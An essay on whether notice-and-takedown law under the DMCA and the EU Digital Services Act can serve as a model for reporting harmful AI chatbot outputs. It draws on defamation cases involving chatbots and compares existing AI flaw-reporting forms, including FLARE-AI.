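# Notice-and-takedown as a model for public flagging of harmful AI outputs

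## How notice-and-takedown works, and what it means to flag an AI output

Notice-and-takedown is a legal procedure for dealing with unlawful material online. Someone who finds the material sends a notice to the service that hosts it, and the service either removes it promptly or risks liability for it. The best-known version is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US copyright law. Several other countries have adopted much of it, according to *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). The European Union has a broader procedure, called notice and action, for all kinds of illegal content.

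People who use AI chatbots come across outputs that someone should review, such as dangerous medical advice, and may want to flag them. A flag is the simplest form of notice, sent through a button or a short form. Whether takedown law is a good model for such flags depends on how the procedure handles an ordinary complaint and how closely AI outputs resemble the material people usually complain about.

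### One photograph, one notice

Take a photographer who finds one of her pictures on a stranger's page at a large web host. She looks up the host's designated agent, a contact whom the host must register with the US Copyright Office if it wants the law's protection, and sends a written notice. Under section 512, whose official text is in govinfo's *Title 17*, the notice must contain substantially the following:

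- her signature, on paper or electronic;
- the work that the page infringes, here the photograph;
- the material she wants removed, with enough information for the host to find it;
- her contact details;
- a statement that she believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law authorises the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she has authority to act for the owner.

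The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that "enough information" often means specific web addresses. The perjury clause covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner, not the claim that the page infringes. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that the page infringes can still owe damages.

If she leaves something out, the defective notice generally does not count as evidence that the host knew about the infringement. But when the notice still identifies the work, the material and the sender, the host gets this protection only if it promptly tries to contact her or takes other reasonable steps to help her complete the notice. The statute therefore makes the host partly responsible for fixing an incomplete notice.

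Once a valid notice arrives, the host must act "expeditiously" to remove the picture or disable access to it. Congress set no fixed deadline, but the Copyright Office expects large services to move faster than small ones. The host does not have to determine whether the stranger infringed. If it removes the picture in good faith, it is not liable to him for the removal, even if a court later finds his use lawful. To keep this protection, the host must promptly take reasonable steps to tell him about the removal and handle his reply as the statute requires.

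That reply is called a counter-notice. The stranger signs it, identifies the picture and where it was posted, and gives his name, address and telephone number. He consents to the jurisdiction of a federal court and agrees to accept legal papers from the photographer. He also states, under penalty of perjury, that he believes in good faith that the host removed the picture through mistake or misidentification. His oath therefore covers the substance of the dispute, while hers covered only her right to complain.

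The host sends her a copy of the counter-notice and must restore the picture 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless she first tells the host that she has sued to restrain him. Even a baseless notice can keep a picture offline for two working weeks after its owner objects. The services that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally described the counter-notice as impractical and little used.

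Section 512 does not compel the host to do any of this, and the Copyright Office says that compliance is always voluntary. A host that complies gets a safe harbour, which shields it from paying damages for its users' infringements and limits the orders a court can make against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies, under which the host need not actively monitor its service. To qualify, the host must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, act when it learns of infringement by some other route, and not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. Services told Urban and colleagues that they regard the safe harbour as fundamental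 to their freedom to operate.

A safe harbour matters to a company only to the extent that the company would be liable without it. In 2026 the US Supreme Court reduced that liability in Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet access company whose subscribers had pirated music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* summarises the ruling as holding that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the piracy and continuing to supply the connection is not enough. A statement in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* describes the decision as narrow, limited to companies that do not host or distribute the material. On that reading, the photographer's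 host still has good reason to answer her. But the ruling matters for anyone who wants to copy this design for AI, because the incentive to answer notices comes almost entirely from the threat of a lawsuit, and a court can reduce that threat without changing the procedure.

### The European version

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Article 16, in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires every hosting service to give any individual or organisation an easy electronic way to report illegal content, whether or not the service is worried about being sued. Illegal content means information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or in relation to an activity, so copyright is only one of many possible grounds for a report.

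In her European notice, the photographer would give reasons why the picture is illegal, its exact electronic location (such as its web address), and her name and email address. She would also state that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. She would not have to sign it or swear an oath. People who report certain sexual offences against children do not have to give their name.

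How a notice affects the host's liability depends on the quality of the notice. Article 6 protects a host that does not know about illegal content, or that acts expeditiously once it does. Under Article 16(3), a notice gives the host that knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". A notice that depends on a fine point of law therefore leaves the protection in place, though the host must still process it. Husovec (2024) stresses in *Principles of the Digital Services Act* that liability for content is a separate question from compliance with the DSA's procedural duties. A host that hides its complaint form can break the DSA without losing its exemption from liability, and a host can be liable for content even if it follows every procedural step.

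The host must confirm receipt of the notice and then decide "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It must tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision, and disclose any use of automation. It may leave the picture alone. If it removes or demotes the picture, or suspends the uploader's account, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader a clear and specific statement of reasons. That statement covers the restriction, the facts behind it, its legal or contractual ground, whether a notice prompted the decision, any use of automation, and how to seek redress.

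These articles have no equivalent of the American timetable for putting material back. An uploader who objects has to complain, and all but the smallest online platforms must keep a free complaint system open for at least six months after the decision, both to the uploader and to the sender of the notice. Under section 512, by contrast, a photographer whose notice the host ignores has little recourse but the courts.

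Article 16 covers only illegal content, so it does not apply to notices about content that merely breaks the host's own rules. Husovec explains that the legislators chose not to use public law to enforce private rules. Article 16 is also limited to specific items that already exist, and it creates no staydown duty to stop removed material from reappearing. The American procedure works item by item too. The Copyright Office tells owners who find their work online again after a takedown that it may be a different instance of the infringement.

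### A dangerous dose

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much of a heart medicine to give her elderly father, and it answers with ten times the safe dose. She checks the leaflet in the box, sees the error and wants to report it. The case is ordinary enough to test the procedure on.

She could not use section 512, because she owns no copyright in the material. Even someone with an obvious stake, such as a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it, usually has no right to send a copyright notice under American law. Congress had to pass a separate law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, to give people a federal procedure for removing intimate images of themselves. The European rule that anybody may complain fits her case much better.

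Her next difficulty is stating what is wrong. The photographer pointed to a work she owned, while the woman can point to the leaflet as good evidence that the answer is mistaken. But a mistaken dose is not plainly illegal information, and Article 16 covers only illegal information. The likelier standard is the chatbot company's own safety policy, but the EU legislators left private rules of that kind out of Article 16. A flagging system for AI would have to include such rules, or somebody would have to write a public standard for dangerous outputs.

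The chatbot's answer is also harder to locate than the photograph, which had a fixed address where everyone saw the same picture. The chatbot composed the dose on the spot, for one person, in a private conversation. The best she can do to locate it is supply a copy of the exchange, and Husovec allows that a screenshot with instructions can stand in for a web address where content has none. But the company needs more than the text of the answer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations with developers, security researchers and others during the building of an open-source form for reporting faults in AI systems. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person reached it and the person's location, which matters for local law. One model family may be available on the company's website, through a programming interface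 and inside other firms' products, and a user of one of those products may not know which model answered.

The analogy is weakest for removal. When the host deletes the photograph, people who visit that page no longer see it. If the chatbot company deletes the woman's conversation, it removes text that only she has read, and the next person who asks about the same medicine gets a new answer that may contain the same error. In takedown terms, every output is a new instance, so she wants something closer to staydown, which Article 16 does not provide.

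There is also no uploader to notify. The nearest equivalent is the person who typed the question, and here she is the one complaining. The people with a reason to object to the remedy are other users. If the company responds by blocking all questions about doses, a nurse who relied on correct answers loses them. Because the company removed nothing that the nurse posted, neither the American message to the uploader nor the European statement of reasons would reach her, and she can't file a counter-notice if she doesn't know about the removal.

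The safe harbour fits badly too. Section 512 protects storage "at the direction of a user", and Article 6 protects the storage of information that a user provided, but the chatbot company's own system produced the wrong dose.

Parts of a chatbot service do resemble hosting, however. ChatGPT users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot adapted to a particular purpose. If one gives other people bad medical advice, OpenAI could notify its maker and take down its listing. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that these custom versions, together with the prompts that ChatGPT stores, make it a hosting service under the DSA, which would bring it within Article 16. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT,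 Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation does not settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because the DSA does not make clear whether a search engine counts as a host. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the plain chat function in its own right, and that the new obligations begin only in January 2027.

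The woman might not know which function she had used. According to a figure Lorente and Gardhouse cite, ChatGPT searches the web in 46 percent of queries. Even if they are right about hosting, the material they describe as hosted is what users put in, and the dose was in the output.

### What exactly is she reporting?

The answer she received is an output, something the model produced once. Any useful repair has to deal with the model's behaviour, meaning its tendency to produce such answers. Her evidence concerns only the output, and identifying the behaviour from it takes work that a copyright notice never requires.

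Suppose the chatbot gives the tenfold dose once in every thousand times someone asks. A reviewer who enters her question 20 times has about a 2 percent chance of seeing the error, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance. A company that tries a few times, sees correct answers and closes the case has been diligent enough by the standards of a web host, whose reviewers can just open the file. But if a million people ask the question, about a thousand will get the wrong dose.

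Longpre and colleagues also distinguish flaws from incidents. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a written or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The chatbot's tendency to give the tenfold dose is a flaw even if everybody who receives it checks the leaflet. If the father takes the tablets and goes to hospital, that is an incident.

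The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. The definition of an incident includes policy violations, so a wrong dose that nobody took might qualify if it broke the company's rules. The FLARE-AI form takes a more practical approach. It opens with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and the answers determine which questions follow. For the woman's report, both answers might well be no. It would then count as a hazard, which is the safety engineer's word for conditions that may lead to an incident.

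Who reports an output matters almost as much as what they report. The woman is the user, so she has the conversation and can say when it took place. She caught the error because she had a leaflet at hand, but a user who trusts the answer won't flag it. User reports will therefore lean towards mistakes that laypeople can recognise, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

If her father is the one harmed, he may never have opened the chatbot. He or his doctor could supply the best evidence of the damage but almost none of the details a developer would need to find the output. The DSA at least does not exclude such people. Husovec notes that notifiers need no legal claim of their own and that organisations can notify without consulting the victim.

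A researcher is in nearly the opposite position. She can ask the question in hundreds of wordings, record the model's version and report how often the answer is wrong. She may have no injured person to point to, and she may use some prompts that no patient would write. She is reporting a behaviour, and European practice offers a partial template for that. When a notice concerns someone's behaviour on a service, such as repeated spamming, rather than a single item, Husovec suggests that it should identify the actor first and then give examples. For an AI system, the actor would be the model, identified by name and version, and the examples would be sample outputs.

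### From intake to escalation

A report about the dose goes through the same steps whoever sends it. At intake, the company receives the report through a form or at an address, along with any details the sender was prompted to supply. Staff or software then check whether the model gave that answer, whether the answer is wrong, and how likely the model is to give it again. The company decides what to do, using a standard that someone has to choose beforehand, and replies to the person who sent the report.

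The remedy might be a new instruction to the model, a filter on questions about doses, or further training. The provider, which is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, may be unable to do all of these if it licensed the model from the developer that trained it. If the provider will not or cannot settle a case, the notifier can try to escalate it. The photographer could go to a federal court, and a European notifier could go to a platform's complaint system, an out-of-court dispute body or a judge. The woman would need a regulator with the power to act on a wrong dose, and if other chatbots give the same wrong dose, someone would have to tell their developers too.

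## Arguments for and against applying takedown rules to AI outputs

Legal scholars began proposing notice procedures for chatbots in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The American proposals mostly concern defamation, because chatbots were making up crimes and attributing them to real people. The main European proposal covers a wider range of outputs. Critics reply that takedown works for copyright only under conditions that chatbots do not meet.

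### Blocking a known falsehood

The best-known American proposal comes from law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He uses the example of a man he calls R.R. A chatbot generated a statement that R.R. had pleaded guilty to a federal crime, and supported it with quotations attributed to publications that had never printed them.

Suppose R.R. writes to tell the company that ordinary searches turn up neither the quotations nor any prosecution. Someone at the company then knows that the program is, or probably is, producing a falsehood about him. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft portion of his article posted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh argues that the company must now take reasonable steps, fairly promptly, to keep the statement from appearing again. He calls this "notice-and-blocking".

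Volokh suggests that the company could avoid retraining the model by filtering each finished answer against a table of assertions it has learned are false. Each valid notice would add a line to the table. He admits that the filter would miss some rewordings and suppress some innocent mentions of R.R. But he argues that most of the damage to a reputation comes from people who simply look up the name, and that anyone who works to get around the filter will probably know the result is unreliable.

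A company that ignores a complaint about a false output risks a defamation suit. Under US law, a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company can hardly know in advance which falsehoods its model will produce about which people, so this standard protects it until somebody complains. Volokh compares a company that then ignores the complaint to a newspaper that lost a Supreme Court case after nobody there listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it was writing about. He makes an exception for genuine disputes. If a chatbot accurately repeats a credible source's allegation and the subject denies it, he is inclined not to make the company investigate.

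The James Madison Institute's December 2025 paper *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* contains a narrower version. The provider would be liable only for a concrete factual allegation with no reasonably traceable source, and only if the user had not asked for it or planted it in the prompt. The complainant would also have to send a notice identifying the exact prompt and output. That would be hard for someone who hears from a colleague that a chatbot called him an embezzler, because he may know roughly what it said but not what the colleague typed.

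### Wider duties and safe harbours

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, proposed extending the DSA's core content moderation rules to large generative models. Users could flag problematic outputs, as could trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices a service must prioritise. The company would then have to modify the model or block the output. This trigger is much wider than Volokh's, and the person flagging need not be the victim. Because regulators enforce the DSA, nobody would have to prove damages in court. Hacker et al. thought the extension was necessary because the DSA covers services that transmit, cache or host other people's information, but Lorente and Gardhouse have since argued that ChatGPT already counts as a host.

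Later European writing has mostly taken the same position. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) favours the DSA over the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, for the risks that generative AI shares with online media. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says that reducing the risks of language models will probably require both automated detection and human feedback, especially from trusted flaggers. This approach is based on social media, and the paper acknowledges that DSA enforcement had started too recently for anyone to judge whether the measures work.

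Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation, since a model has no state of mind to examine. Courts would instead ask whether the company had followed standard practices for reducing false statements, and would grant it a safe harbour if it had. One such practice might be a notice-and-takedown procedure for persistent errors. They admit that takedown is a poor fit for answers written afresh each time, and warn that people could use unsupported claims of defamation to remove true information about themselves.

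The safe harbour that Henderson and colleagues propose would be harder to qualify for than the one in section 512. Under section 512, a web host that responds to takedown notices does not have to show that it built its service well. Under their proposal, a chatbot company that corrected one wrong dosage after another could still lose its protection if it had skipped a standard precaution. They suggest that limits on medical advice might be one such precaution.

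In *An AI's Picture Paints a Thousand Lies* (2023), Garon compares a person who deliberately makes a degrading picture of somebody with an AI system that generates the libel itself, and asks whether the system's owner, the platform running it, the author of the prompt or nobody should be liable. According to Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Garon proposes notice-and-takedown rules for both libel and privacy. Such rules suit a posted picture better than a private chat. Goodyear (2026) argues that platforms would have to adopt notice-and-takedown for deepfakes if the law treated the right to control one's likeness as intellectual property. The duty would fall on the site that hosts the picture, and the company whose tool made it could go on producing others like it.

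### Zhang's objection

Zhang predicts that AI companies will suffer "transplant rejection" if legislators give them a copyright procedure. He argues that takedown depends on three things.

- **Publicity.** Infringing copies circulate in public, so removing them can stop their spread. A chatbot answers one person at a time. If that person reads critically there may be no harm, and he sees no substantial harm to society unless the user passes the answer on.
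- **Clarity.** A copyright owner can point to detailed, verifiable facts. People do not agree on what makes an output problematic, so companies would have to process masses of vague and subjective complaints.
- **Affordability.** A start-up can comply with section 512 without hiring a platoon of lawyers. Complaints about a chatbot would send its researchers back to the training data, and many users would still find the new answers inaccurate or unethical.

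Zhang objects only to compulsory schemes, and points out that chatbot companies have already set up voluntary ones because they face market pressure to improve their answers. He accepts proportionate regulation of privacy and copyright, where he thinks competition between sources of information does not solve the problem.

### How private is a chat?

One of the first American lawsuits over a chatbot's falsehoods fits Zhang's account closely. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) describes how Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarise a real lawsuit. The summary said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and Riehl learned that the story was false when he checked with the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI but admitted he had suffered no damage, and in May 2025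 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

Riehl was sceptical and had a source he could call, and the woman who asked about her father's heart medicine was lucky to have a leaflet, but a reader who trusts the answer can be hurt without telling anyone what it said. The National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot Tessa offline after people discovered that it was giving harmful advice. That advice did not have to circulate in public to be dangerous, and because it was private, fewer people could correct it.

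Some AI answers are fairly public. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer, found that Microsoft's Bing was merging his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. According to his complaint, the combined text appeared at the top of the results for his name, so a prospective client or employer could easily have seen it.

Even a large audience may be impossible to count when each person sees the statement separately. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose. He dropped the plan after a newer version gave the correct story. Browning reports that the cost of suing and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the falsehood also influenced Hood's decision. Zhang treats the private setting as a reason to expect little harm, but it also made it harder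 for Hood to show that any harm had occurred.

### Some complaints are easy to check

Zhang is right that "harmful" is too vague a ground for a compulsory procedure, but many particular complaints are much clearer. A reviewer can check whether a quotation appears in the newspaper, and could have settled Battle's complaint by comparing two biographies. Congress has also defined at least one category precisely. As Lawfare explains, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a notice.

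Copyright is also less clear than Zhang's comparison requires. Urban and colleagues found many questionable claims in real copyright notices. Zhang's own advice to chatbot companies depends on fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges decide fair use by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, so a notice can identify the work and the copy without settling whether the copying was lawful.

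Even when a legal category is precise, people can dispute the facts. The law professors Christa Laser and Eric Goldman debated takedown for deepfakes in Goldman's *Should We Adopt a Notice-and-Takedown Scheme for Deepfakes and Other Inauthentic Media?*. Laser supported it in some circumstances, including for fake pornographic images. Goldman answered that people would use any such scheme to suppress genuine recordings of themselves and escape accountability. If a politician says that an embarrassing video is fake, the complaint is clear, but the reviewer may have no quick way to check it.

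The reviewer may need to see the prompt as well as the output. Henderson and colleagues imagine a chatbot that says a man called Brian Lee committed a robbery. This is a false accusation if the user asked what crimes Lee had committed, but if the user asked for a story about a robber called Brian Lee, it is fiction and the company has not defamed anybody.

A compulsory procedure could be limited to complaints that a reviewer can settle using the conversation and a reliable outside record. R.R.'s invented quotations would qualify. The tenfold dose probably would too, if the rules covered dosing errors, because the reviewer can look up the approved range. Complaints that an answer was biased or insulting would usually have to stay in the voluntary channel.

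### The price of a block

The cost argument depends on companies having to answer complaints by curating data and retraining. Volokh's filter avoids both. Staff would still have to check each notice and tune the filter, which costs money, but The Volokh Conspiracy puts the burden on the company to show that a block is unworkable. Volokh says that companies already filter outputs for other purposes, so a court should not just assume that they can't do so here.

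Battle's experience suggests that blocking a false output once may not be enough. He reported the error through Microsoft's form, received a case number and exchanged emails with the Bing team. According to his complaint, the false results disappeared several times but came back under different web addresses or in other places. Copyright owners face the same problem. Zhang himself mentions in a footnote that critics have long compared copyright takedown to a game of whack-a-mole that uses up service providers' resources. If takedown is burdensome in copyright too, the contrast with chatbots is smaller than his main text suggests.

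Zhang's own test for liability gives another way to think about cost. He would have courts apply the marginal Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a company is negligent if an extra precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B < P × L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blocking the tenfold dose would cost $50,000, including the inconvenience to nurses and other users, and would remove a 10 percent chance of a $2 million injury. The expected saving of $200,000 exceeds the cost, so the company should build the block.

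Before anyone complained, though, the company would have had to search thousands of medicines and wordings to find this mistake. The cost of that search, which might be far more than $200,000, is part of *B*. A good notice removes most of that cost and gives the company evidence about *P*. A company that was careful enough even though it missed the error could therefore be negligent if it left the error in place after a warning. This seems to me the best economic argument for attaching a duty to notices, and it uses the test that Zhang recommends.

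With voluntary channels, companies also have more reason to listen to customers, who might leave for another chatbot, than to other people. Hood complained about what ChatGPT told others, and a company loses little business by disappointing someone like him. Battle had a voluntary channel, but by June 2023 he was getting only generic acknowledgements from it.

### When the company's own system wrote the answer

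A chatbot company cannot easily argue, as a host can, that somebody else supplied the material. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields American online services from liability for what other people post, but not for information the services helped to create. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a conversation between Volokh and law professor Jane Bambauer, presents AI-generated content as falling outside Section 230. Henderson and colleagues are more cautious, since a system that mostly quotes other sources might keep its immunity. Tort scholar John Goldberg, in a review that appears in Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, agrees that AI companies are substantially more exposed to liability than traditional platforms.

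If the AI company is the author of an output, a victim might not need to send a notice. A private person can recover for proven harm caused by a negligent falsehood, and Volokh compares such claims to suits over defectively designed products in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy). Parchomovsky (2026) would move liability for deepfakes to the companies that develop and deploy the tools, so that they build in basic safety measures from the start. For grave and foreseeable harms, this is better than waiting for notices, because the first person to complain has often already been hurt.

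However, American plaintiffs have found it hard to win without a notice. In Walters's case, the Georgia court refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely because it knew that ChatGPT could make mistakes, reasoning that this would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault. It also found no actual malice and observed that Walters had never asked OpenAI to correct or retract the statement. A request might not have changed the outcome, because the court also held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, given the repeated disclaimers. But the ruling is consistent with a distinction that Henderson and colleagues had drawn two years earlier. A company may escape liability if it knows only that its model makes false statements in general, but it may be liable if it knows about a particular recurring falsehood and does nothing.

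Notices have less legal force when the harm is physical. Henderson and colleagues cite a case in which the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for presenting a deadly species as edible. Other American courts have allowed claims over false information that led to injury, so the law is unsettled. If the woman with the wrong dose warned the company and the next patient still took the tablets, her warning might have no clear legal consequence. A regulatory duty like the one Hacker and his co-authors propose would help her more than a defamation rule would.

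Liability based on specific knowledge also gives companies a reason not to look for harmful outputs. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers may avoid asking what their models produce, and a complaints form creates knowledge that could be used against them in court. A safe harbour for companies that act on notices or a legal duty to accept notices would reduce this problem, but the voluntary channels Zhang prefers would not address it.

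A complainant also needs a court that will hear the case. Battle's lawyer sent Microsoft a formal demand in June 2023, and Battle sued in July after its deadline passed. In October 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration because Battle had accepted an arbitration clause in his Microsoft account agreement. As a result, no court publicly ruled on what Microsoft should have done about his repeated notices.

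A case in Delaware may produce one. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his suit and said it opened "a new frontier for defamation law". According to the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, Starbuck alleges that two letters in the summer of 2025 gave Google's legal department further notice of the falsehoods.

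The ruling lets Starbuck's lawsuit continue but does not decide whether Google is liable, and the Hoover Institution describes Delaware's rules for this early stage as unusually permissive. The judge had not seen the letters because nobody had attached them to the court papers. If the letters quoted particular false statements, Google was in much the same position as the company that heard from R.R. Google's lawyers would have learned far less about what to block from a general protest about defamation.

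## Where people can report AI outputs to developers today

Starbuck's letters went to Google's legal department, but most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot will look for a button or a form. The channel they choose affects who reads the report, what details that reader receives and whether the company has to reply.

### Twelve forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before they built FLARE-AI. Four belong to AI developers. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which manage bug reports for other companies, host Anthropic's system and one of OpenAI's two, respectively. The other eight accept reports about any company's AI. They include several databases of AI failures, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and CERT/CC (a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities).

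In the table, "vulnerability" is the security specialist's word for conditions that may lead to an incident.

| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI VRP) | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 |
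| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | No | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities, all incidents | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Hazards, vulnerabilities, all incidents | No | 9 | 10 |
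| OECD | Hazards, vulnerabilities, all incidents | No | 7 | 29 |

Three of the four developer forms are for vulnerabilities, which usually means weaknesses that an attacker could use. The woman whose chatbot gave the tenfold dose has no attacker to describe. If she was using ChatGPT, the closest fit is OpenAI's Report Content form. Longpre and colleagues classify it as a form for safety incidents, and her case may not count as one because nobody took the tablets. She could also flag the answer from inside ChatGPT, an option OpenAI mentions in its EU transparency report for 2024.

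Forms with more fields put people off, and they don't always capture more information. OpenAI's Report Content form has 12 to 15 fields but captures only eight of the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for, the fewest in their survey. Its Bugcrowd form captures 11 with seven fields. Most of the 12 systems record only the name of the model, or leave the version and the product to an open text box, where people may not think to mention them.

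Finding the right form is hard even for specialists. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to a particular flaw. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its programme, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. The databases classify harms differently, so a report written for one does not transfer easily to another.

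Eight of the 12 systems, not including OpenAI's Report Content form, involve some coordination with other organisations after receiving a report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could plausibly have the same fault, so the reporter has to tell each company separately. They also found that recipients want to know whether the reporter has already gone public, because that affects how urgent the report is, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include the question.

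Someone who saves a sexual image of a child as evidence for a report may be breaking the law, because possessing such an image can be a crime whatever the motive. Ordinary takedown mostly avoids this problem because a copyright notice can give the material's address, but a report about a chatbot usually needs a copy of the output. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database has guidance on this in its form, although Google directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

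### One report for several companies

Longpre and another group of co-authors had proposed a remedy in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, workshop participants called for standard flaw reports, AI disclosure programmes and better infrastructure for sharing findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a disclosure coordination centre. A reporter would fill in one standard document, and the centre would send it to the other developers whose systems might have the same flaw.

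The paper also recommended that companies promise to protect researchers who test their systems in good faith. Unlike Section 512, which protects the company that receives a notice, this promise would protect the sender. Researchers have good reason to want that protection when they have to break a chatbot's terms of use to demonstrate a flaw.

FLARE-AI puts part of the proposal into practice. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms to report a shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their site replaces those forms with a single eight-step report.

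The first step has three yes-or-no questions. Two are the questions about harm and bad intent described earlier. Their answers determine what the reporter sees next, so the woman with the wrong dose would not have to answer questions about attackers. The third is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If it does, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

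Only six fields in a FLARE-AI report are compulsory, but a specialist can fill in up to 30. When the reporter selects a product, the site shows links to the company's policies, which should help people who know that an answer is dangerous but not which rule it breaks. The site then suggests recipients based on the report. If the report names a model, the list includes the developer along with relevant security teams, coordinators and databases. The reporter can remove recipients, or download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not require the reporter's name and by default keeps no copy of the report.

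The finished report is machine-readable, so a recipient could group complaints about one model without retyping them. The same format would also make it easy for one careless or automated report to reach dozens of recipients.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from incident databases, bug bounty companies, safety groups and similar bodies. People who file reports wanted a short form, but those who receive them wanted detail. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They found ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the team fixed both problems.

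A member of the public would probably need that option more often, since she may not know which model answered her. But the trials involved specialists, so they provide little evidence about how a worried daughter would manage. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that the people they consulted came mainly from North America and Europe, and that the site does not produce filings in the format a particular regulator requires.

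When the demonstration opened on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, the final step gave the user a list of intended recipients and a file to download. One working connection is to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University says its experts will review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue that software vendors already follow.

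VINCE is a good place to report a trick that makes several chatbots leak private data. It is less clear who would coordinate a report that several chatbots give the same wrong dose, because that is a safety problem without an obvious security weakness. A company's own form is still the better way to reach that company unless FLARE-AI confirms that it delivers reports there.

### OpenAI's European form

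People in the EU can report illegal content to OpenAI through a web form provided under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that reports may lead to removal, restriction or other action. The company asks people to write in English. If they cannot, it translates the message with translation tools and replies in English. Its general contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface.

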